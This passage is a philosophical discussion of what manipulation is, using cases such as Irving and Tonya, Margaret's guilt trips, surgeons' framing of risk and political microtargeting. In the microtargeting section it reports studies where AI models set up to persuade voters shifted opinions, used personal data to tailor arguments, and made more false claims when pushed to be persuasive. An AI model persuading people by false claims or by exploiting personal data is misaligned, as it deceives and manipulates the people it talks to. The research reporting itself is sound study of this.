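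There is still good reason to expect manipulation to harm its target. The welfarist objection is that outsiders usually know less about a person's life than she does. Sunstein, who traces this idea to John Stuart Mill, adds a suspicion about motives. Someone with good reasons can simply offer them, so if he manipulates instead, he may well be serving his own interests. Sunstein calls the norm against manipulation a kind of heuristic, a rule that generally works well but can lead to serious mistakes when the manipulator is well informed and cares about the target.

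The Kantian objection, that manipulation insults people's dignity, doesn't depend on who knows best. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein thinks this insult to dignity underlies the most strongly felt moral objections.

Irving is a good test of the difference because he is well informed, wants nothing for himself, and promotes a choice that Tonya made when she was thinking clearly. The welfarist objection therefore barely applies to him. Yet it seems that he should have found another way if he could, for instance by reminding her of what she said on the day she left. If so, the Kantian objection still applies, and the likelihood of harm is better understood as a common sign of manipulation than as part of what manipulation is.

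In *A Welfarist Approach to Manipulation*, the psychologist Jonathan Baron (2016) tries to give welfarists a better definition. On his account, manipulation is designed to prevent good reflection or the choice it would lead to. Good reflection is open-minded and helps people achieve their goals. Tonya has already made the choice that good reflection would lead to, so Irving doesn't prevent it. If he counts as a manipulator on this account, it must be because he prevents the reflection itself. So even a definition designed for welfarists seems to reach the right verdict about him because of his effect on her thinking, not her welfare.

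### An interest in running her own life

The remaining reply is that Tonya does lose something, because people have an interest in governing their own lives. Sunstein (2016), in *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, allows that dignity might be either part of welfare or a wholly independent value. If it is part of welfare, Irving could make Tonya better off overall and still damage that part. Under the combined definition, he acts against her interests in the third sense, her standing to set and pursue her own ends.

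This is the best of the replies, but its defender has to explain what Tonya has lost. She gets what she decided on, and over the following years she has much more control of her life than she would have had with a partner who controlled her money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that manipulation can undermine a person's autonomy in the short term while enhancing it overall. If the condition concerns Tonya's self-government overall, the counterexample stands, because Irving has promoted her self-government. To save the condition, the defender has to say that it concerns her self-government during the week in which he frightened her.

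Suppose that during the same week Tonya's sister reads to her from the diary Tonya kept while she was with her partner. This also frightens Tonya, perhaps more than the news stories did, and keeps her away. But the sister doesn't seem to interfere with Tonya's standing to run her own life. Irving and both women want the same result, so the difference must lie in how the two influences work. The diary shows Tonya what going back would really be like, while the news stories make her act on a danger that Irving doesn't believe in.

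If a target's "interests" means her interest in governing her own life by her own judgement of her situation at the time, then anyone who corrupts or exploits that judgement acts against her interests. The against-interests condition is then about her capacity to respond to reasons, which makes it a version of the rational-agency account under another name.

Work on paternalism supports this reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines paternalism as interference with another person against their will, on the ground that they will be better off or protected from harm. In *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, Cholbi argues that paternalism is wrong because paternalists substitute their own judgement for the rational will of the person they want to help. He divides rational agency into three powers: recognition, discrimination and satisfaction. A related essay published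 by LSE explains recognition as the capacity to see an option as worth considering, and satisfaction as the power to carry out an option one is committed to. People have more reason to resent interference with recognition than with satisfaction, because recognition is closer to what they value and why. Hiding Tonya's car keys would interfere with satisfaction, while making the old flat unthinkable interferes with recognition. If the ranking is right, Irving's method may be the more intrusive of the two, although it leaves her free to walk out of the door.

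### Whether a kind manipulator uses anyone

Besides the against-interests condition, Irving may fail to meet the combined definition's requirement that he use Tonya merely as a means. His end is her own good, and Kleingeld at one point held that a well-meaning rescuer doesn't use the person he rescues at all.

Renzo replies that a benevolent manipulator still imposes an end. In the passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he imagines someone being manipulated so that she achieves a goal she wants to pursue. The manipulator makes her happiness his end, but he doesn't treat her as free to choose whether and how to pursue her own ends. He imposes on her the end of getting what she was already pursuing.

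Renzo has a point, although "imposing" is a strange word for giving people what they have already chosen. Tonya's decision to leave was hers to revise, even if going back would probably have been a terrible mistake, and Irving treats that decision as final. But her sister has the same end, and no one would say that she imposes it by reading from the diary. So it is Irving's method that makes this a case of imposing, and Renzo's reply depends on his theory that manipulation turns a person's agency against itself.

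Consent complicates this further. Suppose that when Tonya first left she told Irving, "If I ever talk about going back, scare me out of it." He now tells her the frightening stories only because she asked him to. On Kleingeld's reading, he doesn't use her merely as a means, because he makes his action depend on her consent. The combined definition then implies that he doesn't manipulate her. Sunstein holds that consent justifies manipulation, which suggests that Irving still manipulates her. That description seems more natural, because the stories affect Tonya just as they did before. But the case is less clear than the original, since one could also say that Tonya is managing her own weakness with Irving's help.

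### Buss on autonomy and romance

If the objection to Irving is that he interferes with Tonya's self-government, Sarah Buss's doubts about manipulation and autonomy apply to him as well as to Iago. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out her argument, she first points out that manipulators don't take away their targets' ability to choose, and usually rely on it. Second, she denies that an autonomous person would rationally refuse to be manipulated, because manipulation and deception are pervasive and often benign, even valuable. Her main example is romantic love, which she says often involves a good deal of manipulation and may even require it.

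One of Gorin's arguments strengthens the first part. On a well-known type of theory, people act autonomously when the desires that move them are the ones they want to be moved by. Gorin points out that a manipulator can create this match as easily as he can destroy it. Tonya wants to go back, but she also wants not to act on that desire. By frightening her, Irving makes sure she doesn't act on it. He has still manipulated her, but on this theory he has also made her more autonomous.

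The usual response is to adopt a more demanding idea of autonomy, on which false beliefs and other faulty states of mind reduce a person's autonomy even when she still chooses. This response can draw on Buss herself, whom Gorin quotes as saying that manipulation can prevent someone from "governing herself with an accurate understanding of her situation". Tonya governs herself that week, but with an inaccurate understanding of her situation. A rational-agency account can rely on her inaccurate understanding without deciding whether it makes her less autonomous.

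The second part of Buss's argument is more about whether manipulation is wrong than about what it is. Her defenders could add an example Sunstein mentions, the smoker who desperately wants to quit and would be glad if someone manipulated him into it. Opponents can reply that the forms of manipulation an autonomous person would welcome aren't the wrongful ones. They can also question whether romance involves as much manipulation as Buss supposes. Barnhill thinks that asking someone out in a cute, flirtatious way needn't be manipulation, although the nurse's flirting is. She doesn't put it quite this way, but finding someone charming is a good reason to have dinner with them and a poor reason to take heart medicine.

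Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, goes further and denies that manipulation is even pro tanto wrong, arguing that no wrong-making feature, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. Whether he is right depends partly on how broadly one uses the word. If welcome flirtation counts as manipulation, it is hard to find anything wrong with every case. Irving's conduct differs because he deliberately gives Tonya a fear he considers unfounded, and she hasn't asked him to.

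### A surgeon's choice of words

Irving distorts Tonya's view of the danger, but a surgeon can influence a patient by telling her the truth. Dr Rasmussin, for example, put Ms Jackson off her treatment by telling her that 10 per cent of patients die. Suppose another surgeon thinks his patient needs an operation. He tells her that 90 per cent of patients survive it, because he expects this to make her agree.

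Barbara McNeil, Stephen Pauker, Harold Sox and Amos Tversky tested this kind of wording in *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies* (1982). They asked 1,153 patients, doctors and students to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some read that of 100 people who have surgery, 90 survive treatment, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five. For radiation the figures were 100, 77 and 22. Others read the same statistics stated as deaths, with 10 people dying during surgery and none during radiation. When the researchers named the two treatments, 18 per cent of those who read the survival figures chose radiation, compared with 44 per cent of those who read the mortality figures. The wording affected the doctors at least as much as the patients.

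Later studies broadly support the finding. Annette Moxey and colleagues reviewed the research in *Describing Treatment Effects to Patients* (2003) and found that people were more likely to prefer surgical and medical treatments when they read about survival. But the effect was less convincing in the better studies and in studies of actual decisions. A surgeon who relies on it may therefore influence a real patient less than the original experiment suggests, though this doesn't change what he is trying to do.

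On a welfare reading, the combined definition implies that the surgeon doesn't manipulate the patient if the operation is best for her. It may imply that he does if he uses the same sentence to recommend an unnecessary operation because he needs the fee. The fee makes his conduct much worse, but it doesn't change how the sentence influences her. In both cases he chooses the wording because it will persuade her, although it gives her no more reason to agree than the other wording would.

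Some defenders of such framing point out that the surgeon has to present the figures somehow, and that even if he gives both, one must come first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a crowded subway car, in which a man on his way to a job interview is bound to bump into other passengers. That doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. Similarly, the surgeon has to choose an order but doesn't have to choose it for its effect. He could say that nine patients in ten survive and one in ten dies, then check that the patient would make the same choice whichever figure she thinks about.

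Sunstein agrees that framing isn't always manipulation, and he judges frames by whether they sufficiently engage people's capacity to deliberate. Officials who warn that skipping a precaution will triple the risk of death, when the risk rises only from 1 to 3 in 100,000, are manipulating people at least mildly. A campaign that describes wasted energy as money lost, rather than as money people could save, probably isn't manipulative, because people can still work out the overall effect. Yet Sunstein counts banks' use of the fear of loss to sell costly overdraft protection as a genuine example of manipulation, partly because the banks were serving themselves. This makes the influencer's interests part of the definition again. He would be more consistent if he said that self-interest strengthens the objection to manipulation, as he does elsewhere, and decided whether the banks manipulated anyone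 by how their message affected customers' thinking.

### Tools and fools

The surgeon's framing is a nudge, a subtle, non-coercive influence meant to improve people's choices. A cafeteria manager uses another when she puts the healthy food where people will see it first. T. M. Wilkinson, whom Sunstein quotes, thinks manipulation perverts choice and insults people's decision-making by treating them as "tools and fools". Manipulation usually treats people as both, but a nudge can treat them as one without the other.

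A manager who wants his customers to be healthier doesn't obviously treat them as tools, since he isn't using them to get anything for himself. He may treat them as fools, if he assumes they would choose badly on their own and doesn't give them reasons. A Kantian can also object that he doesn't know which of his customers have decided to eat less cake, whereas Irving promotes a decision that Tonya has made. According to a review published by the Independent Institute, Mark White argues that paternalists impose on people the interest they promote, and would be doing so even if they knew what people's interests were.

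In Gorin's version of the cafeteria, the manager puts the most profitable items first. He treats his customers as tools, and Gorin thinks he manipulates at least some of them. A manager who earns the same profit by cooking better food also uses his customers to make money, but he doesn't manipulate them. The difference is that the first manager relies on people taking whatever they come to first, whether or not it is worth eating. The health-minded manager relies on the same habit. If this is manipulation when it sells profitable food, it is hard to see why it wouldn't be when it gets people to eat salad, although the benefit to them may be a good reason not to mind.

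## The guilt trip: pressure in plain view

Shoppers rarely notice that a manager has put the salad at eye level, but people usually know when someone is guilt-tripping them. Margaret, a widow, calls her adult son Owen and says that if he doesn't come for Christmas, she will eat alone and be in bed by eight. This is true, and Owen knows why she is telling him.

So far it isn't clear that she manipulates him. Her loneliness is a reason to visit, and he may not have thought about it. Suppose Owen promised in the summer to come, has broken the same promise two years running, and now wants to go skiing. Then he ought to feel guilty, and Margaret helps him feel that guilt. Or suppose he has promised nothing, has a month-old baby, and has spent the last four Christmases with her. Margaret thinks he is entitled to stay at home, but she dwells on the empty chair until he feels that he is abandoning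 her. Or suppose he thinks it over and tells her he has decided to stay at home, and she rings every evening until he gives in.

People commonly call the last two manipulation, but they are hard to reconcile with the view that manipulation bypasses reason or stays hidden. Owen thinks about little else for weeks, so his reason hardly seems bypassed. The political theorist Gregory Whitfield, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires only that manipulators be able to deny their intentions. At first Margaret could say that she was just telling Owen how she felt. By the twelfth call she can hardly deny what she wants, but she is still nagging him.

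### Pressure and weakness

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King offered one of the earliest accounts that fit Margaret's case, in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986). They describe a doctor who makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that taking the drug is best, but feels intimidated and agrees for the sake of a better relationship with the doctor. Refusing would have been awkward and difficult, but not overwhelmingly so. Faden, Beauchamp and King place such cases between rational persuasion and coercion, and call them manipulation.

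In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Kligman and Charles Culver (1992) say that pressure becomes manipulative when A's main intention is to engineer B's assent by deliberately putting pressure on whatever seems manipulable in B's motivation. A is no longer mainly trying to convince B in good faith that doing what A wants fits B's own assessment of the outcomes. Coercion, by contrast, involves incentives so strong that it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to resist them. The shift in A's intention explains why the nightly calls differ from the first one. The first call gave Owen something to consider, but by the twelfth the only new consideration is the prospect of another call.

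Most of these writers claim only that some manipulation is pressure, so the subliminal advert and Iago can still count as manipulation without being pressure. But it is hard to say which pressure is manipulative. A friend who tells Owen that she won't lend him her car again if he keeps returning it with an empty tank puts pressure on him, but nobody would call her manipulative. Cohen gives the example "If you don't accept that job offer, I will leave you!" Depending on the couple, this could be a fair reminder of the consequences of refusing, manipulative pressure or an outright threat. The words are the same in each case, so a theory of pressure has to include what the speaker is doing with them.

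Joel Rudinow had already suggested an answer in *Manipulation* (1978). He starts from the idea that people attempt to manipulate someone if and only if they try to influence that person's behaviour by deception, pressure, or playing on a supposed weakness. He then argues that pressure is manipulative only when the manipulator aims it at a supposed weakness that will make the target unable to resist. His final definition therefore mentions only deception and playing on a supposed weakness.

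This deals with the friend and her car, since not wanting to lose the use of a car isn't a weakness. Owen's case is less clear. A tendency to feel guilty about things that aren't his fault is a weakness, and so is giving in to anyone who pressures him for long enough, but caring whether his mother is lonely is not. Margaret may well rely on all three at once. To separate them, Rudinow needs a standard for what counts as a weakness, and the obvious one is that a weakness makes people respond badly to the reasons they have.

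Rudinow's definition also raises the question of why one word covers both trickery and pressure on a weakness, either of which counts as manipulation. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation tends to combine elements of deception and coercion, and many guilt trips do, because people exaggerate how lonely they will be. But Margaret's calls apply pressure without deception, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it is easy to imagine peer pressure without any false belief, or misdirection without any pressure.

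### Noggle's mistake account

Noggle tries to identify what trickery and pressure have in common. In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, he defends what he calls the Mistake Account, which PhilPeople summarises as the view that manipulation works by introducing a mistake into the target's mental states or processes. This account fits trickery more easily than pressure, since Othello's false belief and his unfounded jealousy, for example, are both mistakes in a broad sense.

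Cohen sets out the argument about pressure from an earlier paper of Noggle's. Suppose that staying at home is better for Owen than visiting, by a certain margin. Margaret could offer him something worth more than that margin, such as a large sum towards a house, or threaten him with something bad enough to outweigh it. Either would make visiting the better option, and he would be sensible to go. Noggle thinks manipulative pressure is too small to change which option is better, so if Owen gives in to it, he chooses the worse one. Philosophers call this akrasia, acting against one's own better judgement, often for the sake of something convenient at the moment. An akratic choice is a mistake even if every belief behind it is true. On this account, manipulation is therefore influence that works by getting someone to make a mistake, either in what they think and feel or in what they choose.

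Noggle's account does well with two of the three versions. When Margaret makes Owen feel that he is abandoning her, his guilt is out of proportion, and she knows it. On this account, that is trickery even though she says nothing false. In the version with the nightly calls, suppose that on the twelfth evening, with the baby crying, Owen says yes just to get off the phone and regrets it as soon as he hangs up. He knew when he said yes that ten minutes of quiet were not worth giving up his daughter's first Christmas at home. Michael Cholbi's work on ego depletion, which the encyclopedia mentions, describes one way this could happen. Resisting temptation may wear people down until they form intentions that don't reflect their considered values.

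When Owen has broken his promise, Noggle's account implies that Margaret doesn't manipulate him, since he should feel guilty and does. Cohen objects that one can "rub it in" manipulatively even when the guilt is deserved. Societies have norms about who may rebuke whom, over what and in what language, and he thinks breaking them can make a justified rebuke manipulative. That seems right if Margaret brings up the promise so often that Owen can't think about anything else, but Noggle can agree, because giving one fact too much attention is a mistake on his account. If she is merely tactless and Owen feels exactly as guilty as he should, she doesn't seem manipulative.

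The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a different worry. On this account, manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad, but people often experience manipulation as a violation. When Owen puts the phone down, he may be annoyed with himself for giving in. He is probably angrier with his mother, both because he will miss a good Christmas and because she manipulated him.

### Giving in to buy peace

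Now suppose Owen isn't worn down. On the twelfth evening he considers that his mother will call every evening for the remaining five weeks, and that his partner has started leaving the room when the phone rings. He concludes, correctly, that two days at Margaret's would be less trouble than thirty-five more calls, so he agrees to go and feels relieved.

He has no false beliefs, doesn't feel guilty, and does what he judges best, so he hasn't made a mistake. The Mistake Account therefore seems to imply that Margaret has not manipulated him. Noggle would also have trouble saying what she has done instead. By his argument, pressure that really makes giving in the sensible choice belongs with rewards or coercion. But Margaret hasn't offered a reward, and by Wood's test she hasn't used coercion either, because not answering the phone is an acceptable alternative.

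Cohen uses an example of Barnhill's to make the same objection. A couple are discussing a camping trip that one of them doesn't want to take. The other calls out to the children, "Who wants to go on a camping trip?" and they cheer. The reluctant partner now correctly judges that going is better than disappointing them. In Cohen's own example, someone can't decide between two options, although one is plainly better by her own standards and may soon disappear. A friend badgers her until she shouts that she'll take it. Cohen counts both cases as manipulation by pressure, but neither target makes a mistake. He adds that being well adapted to social life includes being willing to give way to others sometimes, even when it isn't strictly the best thing to do.

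Noggle could reply that the partner manipulates the situation rather than the person. In a well-known case of this kind from Rudinow, a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward pretends to a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The officer believes him and brings him in. The psychiatrist doesn't believe him, but hospital rules force her to admit him at the officer's request. The man has tampered with the officer's beliefs, but has only manoeuvred the psychiatrist, much as the café owner who dismantled the fountain manoeuvred the walkers. The partner who calls out to the children likewise changes the situation, so that they will now be disappointed if the other refuses, and leaves the other to respond. On this view Margaret has made refusing worse for Owen, and he has sensibly given in.

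It would be odd, though, if Owen's reason for giving in determined whether Margaret had been manipulating him all those evenings. Noggle can avoid this by looking at what she was trying to do, since he defines manipulative pressure as an attempt to get someone to choose akratically. If she was hoping to wear Owen down, she acted manipulatively, even though he agreed for a good reason. But few parents have such a precise plan, and some don't realise that they are sending anyone on a guilt trip. Margaret wants Owen to come for Christmas and probably doesn't mind whether he comes because she has worn him down or because he has weighed his reasons and decided to.

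### Whether Margaret uses her son

Under the combined definition, Margaret manipulates Owen if she uses him merely as a means and against his interests. If using him "merely as a means" requires that he be unable to consent, the definition doesn't apply, because he knows what she wants and can say no. Nor does it apply if he must be unable to share her end, because he can share her end of not being alone at Christmas. On both readings, the Kantian answer misses open guilt trips, as the bypassing account does.

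Kleingeld's reading does better, because it asks whether Margaret makes her plan depend on Owen's agreement. When he has broken his promise, she is asking him to do something he agreed to, and we can suppose she wouldn't have pressed him otherwise. So she doesn't use him merely as a means, although he loses a skiing holiday he would have enjoyed. When he has said no and she keeps ringing, his agreement has stopped being a condition of her plan and become something for her to extract. The same goes for the guilt that she knows he hasn't earned. In both cases he also loses the Christmas he wanted, so the definition counts her as a manipulator. (He does say yes in the end, which brings back the problem of what makes consent genuine.)

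The combined definition even covers the version in which Owen goes to stop his mother's calls. Given that she will keep ringing, he is better off going. But he is worse off than if she had accepted his first answer, and that is the natural comparison when asking what her influence did to him. If Cohen is right that people can manipulate someone who gives in sensibly, the combined definition gets this case right, while the bypassing account and the Mistake Account both get it wrong.

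The definition no longer gives the right answer if Margaret takes over the night feeds and, as she expected, gives Owen his first proper sleep in a month. On a welfare reading, the calls are then no more against his interests than Irving's stories were against Tonya's, so the definition stops counting them as manipulation. The bypassing account doesn't count them as manipulation whether or not Owen benefits.

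The bypassing account does have an advantage in other cases. Suppose Owen backs his car into a neighbour's fence and refuses to pay for it, so the neighbour rings every evening until he does. She doesn't make her plan depend on his agreement, and he ends up poorer. The combined definition, on Kleingeld's reading, therefore implies that she manipulates him. But she is only demanding what he owes her, openly and persistently. The bypassing account correctly classes this as non-manipulative. So does the Mistake Account, because Owen has most reason to pay. A defender of the combined definition could avoid the problem by switching to Fahmy's reading, since the neighbour violates no duty to Owen, but would then have to settle what mothers owe their sons before judging Margaret.

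### A cluster of features

Perhaps manipulation has no definition. Felicia Ackerman argued for this in *The Concept of Manipulativeness* (1995). She connects the word with features including inhibiting rational deliberation, deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness, playing on non-rational impulses and being unethical. In her view, no single feature is necessary or sufficient for an influence to be manipulative. She calls this "combinatorial vagueness".

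Cohen's version is more elaborate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he treats manipulation as a cluster concept, so an influence is manipulative to the extent that it resembles the clearest examples. The cluster is united by a metaphor he calls "mechanification", operating a person as one would operate a mechanism. How apt the metaphor is depends on whether the influencer intends to influence in this way, gets into the target's head, exploits psychological vulnerabilities, and is less than transparent. It also depends on whether the influence has effects the target doesn't want and departs from what people would expect in the situation. Most of these features come in degrees, so no sharp line separates manipulation from other influence.

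This fits the uncertainty about Margaret fairly well. When she works on Owen's guilt about the empty chair, she uses her understanding of him to exploit a vulnerability, with results he doesn't want. She is fairly open about it, which makes the case less like Iago's. The nightly calls require much less understanding of Owen, since they would annoy almost anybody, which may be why some people would rather call them pestering. Shouting to the children about camping is cleverer than nagging, but it exploits nothing worse than a parent's affection.

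Cohen's view can also account for facts that definitions tend to leave out, such as who raised the subject. In an example from *An Elusive Concept*, Dina asks David whether she should go to a party, and he truthfully tells her about the useful people she would meet, though he is really hoping she will bring a friend he likes. Cohen doesn't think this is manipulation, because David was answering her question. But Cohen thinks it would be manipulation if David approached her with the same advice, knowing that she is attracted to him. Similarly, if Owen asks his mother what she will be doing at Christmas and she says "I'll be on my own", she is simply answering his question.

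However, this view explains less. It also seems close to circular, because one of the features that make the metaphor of mechanification apt is the intention to influence someone "in a mechanifying way." And two people who disagree about whether Margaret is manipulating Owen can agree on every feature and still have no way to settle how much each one counts. The concept may just be like that. But then "unwanted effects" and "exploits a vulnerability" are two features among several, so neither the against-interests condition nor damage to the target's reasoning could be what makes an influence manipulation. Before accepting this, we should ask whether all the cases on which the definitions disagree are manipulation. The cheering children are a good test, because someone who thinks the partner only changed the situation will not see a counterexample there.

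### Rights in place of a definition

We may not need to decide whether Margaret manipulates Owen to know whether she wrongs him. *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* (Gibert 2023) defends a "Reductive View" on which manipulation adds no wrong of its own. On this view, manipulating someone is wrong if, only if, and because it influences their practical reasoning, other than by giving them additional reasons, in a way that infringes some other right they have against interference.

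Gibert argues mainly from cases where someone makes another person's reasoning worse and seems to do nothing wrong. Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, describes several. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits before the ties, so that the ties will seem cheap. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing safe, and the opponent starts taking foolish shots. Gibert thinks these acts are not even pro tanto wrong. If she is right, worsening someone's reasoning can't be what makes wrongful manipulation wrong.

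Parmer replies that the moral status of such tactics is in dispute, and that where they are permissible, conventions of competition may explain why. People who play basketball have some idea of what tactics to expect, and those tactics arguably make the game better. No such convention obviously covers a widow and her son, so a defender of this reply can excuse the player and still blame Margaret simply for manipulating Owen.

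Defenders of the Reductive View must also identify a right that each wrongful manipulator infringes. This is easy enough with the nightly calls, since Owen plausibly has a right not to be rung by people he has asked to stop. The undeserved guilt is harder, because in that case Margaret rang once, said nothing false and threatened nothing. In a similar case that Parmer discusses, Molly truthfully tells Tom, who is not tall, that Sue has only ever dated tall men. She wants him to conclude wrongly that Sue isn't interested, so that she can date him herself. Gibert says that Molly infringes Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer objects that this is ad hoc, because Gibert has no general theory of such rights, and any theory she adopted would have to forbid misleading people while permitting manipulating them. Owen would presumably need a right not to have someone inflate his guilt, which looks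 much like a right not to be manipulated in one particular way.

Massimo Renzo is another of Gibert's critics, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites his *Manipulation and Practical Agency* (2025) on this point. He has a direct answer to her because he thinks manipulators wrongfully use people by turning their own agency against itself. Owen's concern for Margaret normally helps him see what he has reason to do, but she uses it to make him misjudge his reasons. If that wrongs him, no further right is needed to explain the wrong. Gibert could try to add to her list a right against having one's own agency turned against itself. But that would come very close to a right against being prevented from acting autonomously, and in the introduction to her paper, which Soziopolis reproduces, she says that the rights she has in mind are not of that kind.

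Renzo's answer works less well for the version of Owen who weighs his options and gives in to end the calls, since his capacity to respond to reasons is fully intact. If Margaret wrongs him, it is probably by continuing to ring after he told her to stop.

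## Political microtargeting: voters used without regard for their consent

In political microtargeting, a campaign collects data about individual voters and uses it to decide which message each of them sees. It can try to influence millions of people this way without finding out whether they would consent. The campaign may only tell families about family aid and students about student benefits, an example from *Online Political Microtargeting* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Möller and colleagues, 2018). A more worrying version fits the message to the voter's personality.

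### Finding the introverts

A campaign can't give every voter a personality test, so it has to guess. A program first studies people whose test results and online activity are both available, and learns which words or "likes" go with which traits. It can then estimate the traits of people who have never taken a test. With a few dozen likes, one such program judged personality more accurately than people's friends or colleagues did, and with 300 it beat their spouses, according to *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits*. The campaign then writes several versions of an advert and shows each group the version that should suit it. (Here people choose the tactic, whereas some systems learn tactics by themselves.)

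The method became notorious through Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Its chief executive boasted of swaying voters by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities (Simchon et al., 2024, *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*), but nobody knows how much difference the firm made.

Brahim Zarouali, Tom Dobber, Guy de Pauw and Claes de Vreese (2020) tested microtargeting in two Dutch experiments. Participants wrote a message on a mock website resembling Facebook, and an algorithm used their wording to sort them into introverts and extraverts (DutchNews, *Micro-targeting can influence voting choice, UvA research project shows*, 2020). They then saw an invented political advert that either matched their type or didn't. The first experiment advertised a left-wing green party, and the version for extraverts used confident, dominant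 language full of assertions and commands. Extraverts who read it liked the party more than those who read a mismatched version. The second experiment advertised a right-wing liberal party. Introverts responded more strongly to "the safety of our country is at stake", and extraverts to "our country is safer than ever".

These results are about what people thought of a party just after reading one advert. Dobber told a Dutch broadcaster that microtargeting couldn't turn a supporter of the right-wing VVD into a GroenLinks voter, but could give someone a final push towards a party. The researchers also warned against treating a person's writing as certain evidence of their true personality. Four years later, *Personality and susceptibility to political microtargeting* (2024), a follow-up experiment with 280 people, still described the evidence that such methods work as very limited.

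Comparing matched adverts with mismatched ones also doesn't show whether tailoring beats a single good advert for everybody, which is what a campaign needs to know. The matched adverts may do better only because the mismatch makes the others less persuasive. In two experiments on charity appeals, *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found that wrongly personalised messages consistently did worse than generic ones, while correctly personalised messages beat generic ones in only one of the two.

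In the largest experiments, personalised messages were slightly more persuasive than generic ones. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with AI models set up to persuade them. Conversations without personalisation moved people by about 8.5 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. Giving the model information about the person added 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalising added more than one point. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence raised the effect much more, from 8.3 points to 10.6, although the most persuasive models also made more false claims under this instruction. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found in American experiments that microtargeted messages were not clearly more persuasive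 than a generic one.

Some evidence suggests that tailoring does make messages more persuasive. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), the odds of a change of opinion were 81.7 per cent higher when people debated an AI model that had personal information about them than when they debated another human. That figure combines the effect of tailoring with the effect of debating an AI, but the AI's advantage was considerably smaller when it had no personal information. *Sensed but Not Told* (November 2026) still described the findings on tailoring as divided.

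None of these large experiments tested exactly what the Dutch researchers did. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models people's existing opinions and demographic details, not personality traits inferred from their posts. But it seems likely that tailoring adds a little to political persuasion, and that AI can be very persuasive without it. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had models argue for one of the leading candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. The conversations changed people's preferences more than video adverts typically do. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect in a real campaign might differ, as Nature Asia (2025) points out.

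### If the advert changes no votes

If microtargeting is wrong only because of its effects, a party whose adverts persuade nobody has done nothing wrong. Fleur Jongepier and Jan Willem Wieland (2022), in *Microtargeting People as a Mere Means*, want a criticism that doesn't have to wait for the experiments. They mention a colleague who, faced with personalised adverts, minded the advertiser's indifferent attitude more than the risk of buying unwanted shoes. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

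1. It is wrong to use a person merely as a means.
2. A party uses people merely as a means if it uses them without adequately caring whether they consent.
3. A party that microtargets voters in the usual way uses them without adequately caring whether they consent.
4. So it wrongs those voters, whether or not its adverts change any votes.

Step 2 adapts Kleingeld's theory, in which the test is whether A makes the use of B conditional on B's consent. Jongepier and Wieland add that the right reasoning isn't enough, since a firm might sincerely resolve to target only people who agree, and then forget to ask them or hire nobody to record the answers. They also hold that staying ignorant doesn't excuse a political party. If it pays an advertiser a bonus for every extra vote and avoids learning how the advertiser gets them, it can still be using voters merely as a means.

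A party uses people even when it fails to change their votes, because it has used their data and attention and has tried to use their votes. The attempt alone shows how little the party cares about their agreement.

Jongepier and Wieland adapt Kleingeld's dictator example to show why the party's attitude matters more than the voter's consent. A firm called Oxbridge Analytica builds profiles of people's moral principles to help get a fascist leader elected. One user, Frank, thinks carefully and genuinely consents, because he believes in the cause and thinks it justifies any means. The firm assumes that nobody consents, and its head would laugh with contempt on hearing about Frank. Jongepier and Wieland conclude that the firm uses Frank merely as a means, like everyone else.

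That seems right about the firm's attitude. But if Frank knows how the adverts work, discounts them and votes from long-held convictions, the firm has only tried to manipulate him, just as the borrower only tried to manipulate the lender who saw through the false promise.

### What voters would be agreeing to

The party could ask voters for permission to deceive them, but the request would baffle them. It could instead ask for permission to select adverts by personality. Jongepier and Wieland doubt that this would work either, because a voter who is warned that an advert targets her personality will probably not respond to it as intended.

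This claim is testable, and it doesn't hold up well. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies with 1,767 participants in all. People rated the text of real political adverts, some of which suited their degree of openness to new experience. Before some of these, a popup warned that the advert seemed to be written to appeal to them in particular. On a five-point scale, people rated the adverts that suited them 0.15 to 0.22 points more persuasive than the others. The warning reduced the rating by 0.06 points at most, which the researchers consider practically nothing.

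The participants gave ratings rather than votes, and they had knowingly answered the personality questions, which may have made the targeting seem less intrusive. Still, the result fits Klenk's example of Zaire, who knew why she was seeing adverts for baby products and was moved by them anyway. A party could probably tell voters what it was doing and lose little influence over them. So a party that doesn't ask for consent can't defend itself by saying that asking would make the method useless.

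Jongepier and Wieland settle on a different question, "can we have your vote?" Every party wants a yes, just as Facebook wants people to click "accept", but Jongepier and Wieland also require the party to care about the answer in the right way. It must want the vote as a political choice, made by a citizen who can make up her own mind. Such a party would tell people about its record and priorities, and would accept losing the votes of those who didn't like them.

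### One advert, item by item

To make "adequately caring" more definite, Jongepier and Wieland list eleven ways of failing to care adequately. They apply only a few of these to microtargeting, but all eleven can be checked against the second Dutch advert. Suppose software has used Sanne's posts to classify her as an introvert. The party shows her the version in which the country's safety is at stake, and her extraverted brother Daan the version in which the country is safer than ever.

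| Way of failing to care | What the party does to Sanne |
|---|---|
| (a) Not noticing her | Software reads her posts closely, but nobody at the party knows she exists. |
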